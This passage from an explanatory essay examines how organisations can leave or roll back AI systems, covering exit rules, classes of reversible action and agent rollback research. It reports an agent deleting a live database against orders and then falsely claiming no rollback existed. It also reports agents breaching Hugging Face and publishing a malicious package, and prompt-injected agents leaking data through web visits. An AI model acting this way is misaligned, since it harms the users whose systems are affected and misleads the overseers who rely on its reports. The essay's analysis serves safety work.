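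The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR's new results likely understate the benefit. The refusals are evidence of dependence, because dependence includes losses that people could bear but won't, but they don't show how large those losses would be. The developers in the first trial would presumably have missed their AI tools too, even though they worked faster without them. A board that asks its staff whether they could manage without the scheduler may get an equally unreliable answer, and it would learn more by switching the scheduler off in one ward for a day.

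### Paying for a way out in advance

Much of this evidence fits a view between the optimists' and the sceptics': an organisation can keep the ability to leave an AI system, but only if it prepares before it needs to leave. Michael reached a similar view after the dispute, when he said the main lesson was to have several models. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise advise preparing for faults in advance.

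The cost is easy to underestimate or to put off. Suppose the hospital could keep a second scheduler tested and ready for £200,000 a year. If it lost its main supplier, disruption costing £500,000 a month would last one month with the second scheduler and seven months without it. The second scheduler would avoid six months of disruption and save £3 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it exceeds 200,000 / 3,000,000, or about 7% a year. A board that puts the chance at 3% will decline, and in most years it will appear to have been right. The calculation leaves out the bargaining power that a second supplier gives the hospital when the first one raises its price.

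A second supplier is much less useful if its product runs on the same underlying model, or if it has never handled the hospital's real work, so preparation has to include rehearsals. Many hospitals already practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail. Similarly, a hospital could run the second scheduler for one week in every quarter, and have staff draw up a theatre list by hand often enough to stay able to do it.

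The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. This would normally include a supplier's AI model used for such a function. The bank or insurer must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service going. Before signing, the bank or insurer must consider whether it is becoming too reliant on one supplier or on a supplier that would be hard to replace.

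If the Pentagon had been under such a rule in 2025, it would have had to name and test an alternative to Claude before January 2026, when its leaders discovered that they had none. The transition period also matters. Hegseth's six months were in effect an improvised transition period, and the migration would have been far more disruptive if Anthropic had switched Claude off in March.

DORA's weakness is that each bank plans for its own exit. If twenty banks use one model and all name the same competitor as their alternative, each plan may pass its test. But if the model fails for everyone on the same day, the competitor may not have the computing capacity to serve all twenty. An exit plan can also consist entirely of moves to other AI systems. DORA allows a bank to bring the work back in-house but doesn't require it to keep staff who could do the work by hand.

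The EU's AI Act deals more with faults in AI systems than with switching away from them. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's design must let the person overseeing it stop it safely. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover only certain regulated products and the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes software that ranks emergency patients, but it is debatable whether the Act's rules would cover a scheduler for planned operations.

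The value of a duty to suspend a system depends on what can replace it. Under the Act, a hospital could be legally required to stop using its scheduling system without being required to keep staff who can write the theatre list themselves. If it had no such staff, its managers would have a strong incentive not to conclude that the system was dangerous. This is the sceptics' argument applied to the law. A duty to correct faults therefore works better alongside a duty to prepare for doing without the system. In Europe, banks have detailed rules on such preparation, while hospitals have only more general rules on keeping services running.

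The cases fit the intermediate view fairly well, though none of them tests it properly. Fable 5's customers had a fallback ready and needed it after only a few days of use, while the Pentagon had none ready and needed seven months to switch, with the old system still running. A fair test would compare two similar organisations, one prepared and one not, that lost the same system on the same day. The Pentagon may eventually provide the prepared half of that comparison. If it drops another supplier and the change takes weeks, its new arrangement will have been worth the money.

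Having several suppliers would not prepare the hospital to work without AI. That preparation is harder to justify, because the hospital would have to keep at least two planners drawing up real theatre lists every week, although the software would usually draw up better ones. Some patients would wait a little longer as a result. The board would have to defend that to them every year, even though the network failure it was preparing for might never happen.

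## What a rollback leaves unchanged in the world

If the supplier restores February's version of the scheduler on 31 March, the new schedules are fair from that evening. But March's version has already sent letters, given slots away and kept some patients waiting for weeks, and restoring the old weights changes none of that.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally divides the state of an AI agent that uses tools such as email and databases into two layers. The first holds the agent's instructions, its reasoning and the results it has collected so far. An operator can always cut this layer back to an earlier point because it is only data. The second layer is whatever the agent's actions have changed in the outside world, which an operator can restore only as far as those actions can be undone. Model weights are like the first layer in that an operator with a saved copy can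 always load it.

Rolling back a model can leave its memory files unchanged. If March's version recorded that a patient is unreliable, February's version may read the note and act on it. The supplier can also restore the old memory file, if it kept a copy, but that erases anything useful from March, such as a surgeon's new working days. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, counts memory, prompts and tools as parts of an agent's configuration along with the model. He points out that even restoring the whole configuration can't undo irreversible actions outside it.

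### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

- **Read-only** actions, such as looking up a record, change nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- **Restorable** actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file and then deleting it leaves things as they were.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a compensating action can bring about an acceptable state. An agent that has sent a mistaken email can send a correction, and one that has booked a ticket can cancel it for a fee.
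- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

Some losses are therefore unavoidable. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that its user no longer wants, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for it, and an unwanted irreversible action leaves the user with a result that is partly wrong. The proof mostly restates the definitions, but it does show that a more capable model cannot always repair the damage done by a worse one, for example when an email has already been sent.

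The researchers also ran 1,008 tests in which agents used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, the user changed the instructions in a way that contradicted something the agent had already done. Going back only to the first conflicting action produced work about as good as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5, as scored by another AI model), and it discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4. Agents that had the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, higher than those that restarted completely, although at least one restarted run did badly because it ran out of steps.

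The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, so if it fails halfway, the system undoes all its changes. This works badly for long transactions, because they tie up resources that shorter ones need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. If the saga stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed steps did.

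Other people may act on a transaction's intermediate results before it is reversed. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, which Korth wrote with two colleagues in 1990, gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The shop can refund the money, but the sale may already have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and somebody has to decide whether to reverse those as well. Undoing everything that depended on the sale could set off an uncontrollable chain of cancellations. Korth and his colleagues prefer to leave the later transactions alone and aim for a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the sale.

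### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) applies this scheme to the tools that AI agents use now. It adds a class called "hard to recover", for effects that take a person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair. It calls an action restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

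The two researchers drafted labels for 536 tools. They labelled 333 as read-only, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible, and only about 15% are restorable.

These labels are a weak basis for firm conclusions. The researchers drafted them with AI assistance. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others classed the tool as harder to undo than the draft did. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool.

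In one recovery experiment, an agent edited a file and a person later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the person's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions and merged them removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

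The same problem occurred in a database when an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so anyone who checked only for a return to the starting state would have counted the recovery as perfect. In Git, a system programmers use to record versions of their code, a command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the main line of work and left the agent's in place.

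Whether people could undo an action at all sometimes depended on the software they were using. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a more elaborate editor.

The researchers chose all these small, made-up cases to test particular claims. They ran recovery tests on only a handful of the 536 tools, and nobody edited anything during a recovery. The experiments show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

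A rollback can also go wrong because conditions have changed since the older version last ran. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm. After upgrading one of its skills, they added noise to its sensors, delayed its motors or changed the objects it had to handle, and then rolled back the upgrade. The rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of 240 attempts. The arm's task performance recovered only partly, and the paper gives no figure for how much.

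We would expect only a partial recovery, since the older version had to work with the same noisy sensors. Qin and colleagues calculate that the success rate would have dropped to 58% if they hadn't checked, before each upgrade, that a rollback would still be possible. A simulated arm is very different from a language model, so the percentages may not carry over. But the hospital has changed too. It has closed beds and lost planners, and February's version of the scheduler has never run under these conditions.

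### Undoing 10,000 actions

An invented example shows how these difficulties combine. Suppose March's version of the scheduler took 10,000 actions before anyone noticed the fault.

| Class | Actions | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 9,000 | Looking up a patient's record | None needed |
| Restorable | 800 | Moving a booking | Move it back |
| Compensable | 180 | Writing to a patient with a later date | A correction and an apology |
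| Irreversible | 20 | Sending a diagnosis to the wrong address | None available |

On paper this looks manageable. The hospital can ignore or exactly reverse 98% of the actions. If each compensation takes 15 minutes of staff time, the 180 letters need 45 hours. The 20 irreversible actions may do more harm than all the rest, but the hospital can list them.

The 800 restorable actions are harder to reverse than the label suggests, because they depend on one another. Say the scheduler moved Mrs Ahmed from Tuesday to Thursday and then gave her Tuesday slot to Mr Brown. If the hospital tries to reverse the first move first, it finds the slot taken. It has to work backwards, moving Mr Brown out before it can move Mrs Ahmed in. (The procedure that Zhai and colleagues print works forwards from the earliest conflict, so it would need changing for a case like this.)

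Meanwhile, people have been editing the same schedule. A nurse may have moved Mr Brown again to fit round his dialysis, or he may have arranged time off work for Tuesday. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone changes a given booking or comes to rely on it. After 30 days, this will have happened to about 208 of the 800 bookings (26%), and after 90 days to about 476.

The order of the moves makes this much worse. If the 800 moves form 100 chains of eight, in which each move took a slot that the previous one freed, the hospital can fully reverse a chain only if nobody has touched any part of it. The chance of that after 30 days is 0.74^8, or about 9%. The hospital could therefore fully reverse about nine of the 100 chains, and someone would have to talk to patients and staff about the other 91.

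Restoring a saved copy of the whole schedule would avoid the puzzle, but it would also delete every booking, cancellation and holiday that people had entered since. Some moves can no longer be reversed because the patient's original appointment date has passed. Over time, restorable actions become ones that can only be compensated for, which is another reason why finding the fault quickly matters so much.

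Even the 9,000 read-only actions may not all be harmless. An agent that has read confidential records can leak them by visiting a web page, since the address it requests can carry information to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded tests in which outsiders had planted malicious instructions for agents. A rule that treated web visits as possible leaks flagged all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 when the rule treated web visits as ordinary reading.

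### A deleted database and two intrusions

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible.

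This was wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's documentation said its rollback covered database changes. The documentation also said that a rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If customers had been adding records all day, Lemkin would have lost those records by restoring the database.

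He nearly lost the data anyway, because he relied on the system that had deleted it to tell him whether it could be restored. The data was recoverable all along, but only by someone who knew that or was willing to try. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and improve its rollback system. Those changes protect customers against the next agent's mistakes whether or not anyone retrains it.

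Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. After a break-in like this, the victim can replace passwords and rebuild its servers, but it can't undo an intruder's having seen private data. OpenAI could at least search its own systems for any copies of the data and delete them.

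On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. Anadolu Agency reported that the package ran on 15 systems. Removing a package from the library stops new downloads, but neither that nor rolling back the model repairs systems that have already run it. Their owners have to find out what the package did and clean up each machine.

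### Code that outlives its author

Most of what AI leaves behind is work that people asked for and wanted to keep. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Both companies sell AI programming tools, and their figures measure slightly different things.

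A successful program can stay in use for decades, so much of the code that AI models write will outlast the models themselves. Suppose developers discover in 2028 that a model retired in 2027 left a subtle security hole in about one in every 1,000 changes it made. The model would already be out of service, so there would be no need to roll it back, but the holes would still be in the code.

Faulty code can be hard to undo even though systems like Git keep every earlier version. Other programmers have built on the faulty changes, so removing them would break sound work, which is the problem Korth and his colleagues described. A company in this position would have to search beyond the changes it already suspected and repair the holes one at a time.

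A model can also pass on its traits to later models that train on its output. Publishing a model's weights goes further, because it gives outsiders the whole system. By Waghmare and Sufi's standards, publishing weights is irreversible once an outsider downloads them.

### Are a person's mistakes any easier to undo?

Optimists can fairly reply that removing a person doesn't undo what they did either. If the landowner's steward sells a field or insults a tenant, dismissing him won't get the field back or mend the quarrel. A retired programmer's bugs also stay in the software. The argument about dependence rests on a comparison between AI and human experts and servants, and neither has an obvious advantage on this point.

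An AI scheduler can take many more actions than a human planner before anyone steps in. A planner who makes 40 entries or enquiries a day takes 250 working days, about a year, to reach 10,000 actions. Any harm builds up slowly, and her colleagues have that year to notice a pattern. An AI scheduler could take 10,000 actions in an afternoon. If both make 20 irreversible mistakes per 10,000 actions, the scheduler could make all 20 on its first day.

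Speed matters less if the operator can stop dangerous actions in advance, which is the optimists' strongest argument. In the invented example, a person would have to review only 20 actions in 10,000 beforehand to catch every irreversible one, or 200 to catch the compensable ones as well. Operators can also change the tools, as Zhai and colleagues recommend, so that agents take irreversible steps last and more actions can be undone. The hospital could hold every letter for 24 hours, which would make a day's worth of letters restorable with almost no drawback. An employer could do the same with a human planner's letters, but few people would tolerate having all their work held back and checked.

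Approval depends on someone classifying each action correctly, and the disagreement over the 536 draft labels suggests that this is difficult. The rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested would also have interrupted people 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless recorded tasks, or about 1.6 times per task. People interrupted this often may well approve actions without checking them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

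Showing users which actions can be undone may help them, but it can also mislead them. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and warns users when a colleague has changed the same item. They caution that "a checkpoint is not time travel". In a study with 37 people, users of this interface felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the system more than users of an ordinary chat window. But the study replayed the same outcomes in both conditions, so the agent's actual performance was no better.

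The optimists also reply that AI systems leave better records than people do. An operator can log every action an agent takes, whereas a steward may not remember why he moved a boundary stone. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

A good log makes the 10,000 actions much easier to sort, and without one the hospital might never find the 20 that matter most. But as Waghmare and Sufi note, a log meets only the first of their three requirements. It can record the earlier state without giving anyone the power to restore it, and it can't make outsiders forget what they have seen. A log is also useful only once somebody reads it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then Hugging Face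 had disclosed the break-in.

The third reply is that AI can redo old work faster than people could. In 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running software written in JavaScript, from one programming language to another, porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At that speed, faulty code from a retired model looks much less permanent. A later model could search all of the old code for security holes and replace whatever it found, and the same approach might work for the hospital's tangled bookings.

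Porting a program is an unusually favourable case, because the old version shows what the new one should do and programmers can compare the results of running both. The comparison is less useful when they distrust the old version, since a faithful copy would reproduce its security holes. They would then need an independent description of how the program should behave, and nobody may have written one for code that an AI system produced quickly.

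This remedy also relies on another AI system. A reviewer who could properly check 2,400 lines a day would need about 223 working days to read Bun's half a million lines, so a company that wants the work done in 11 days has to trust the new model or use a third model to check it. The company can get rid of one model's mistakes this way, but it ends up with code that no person has read.
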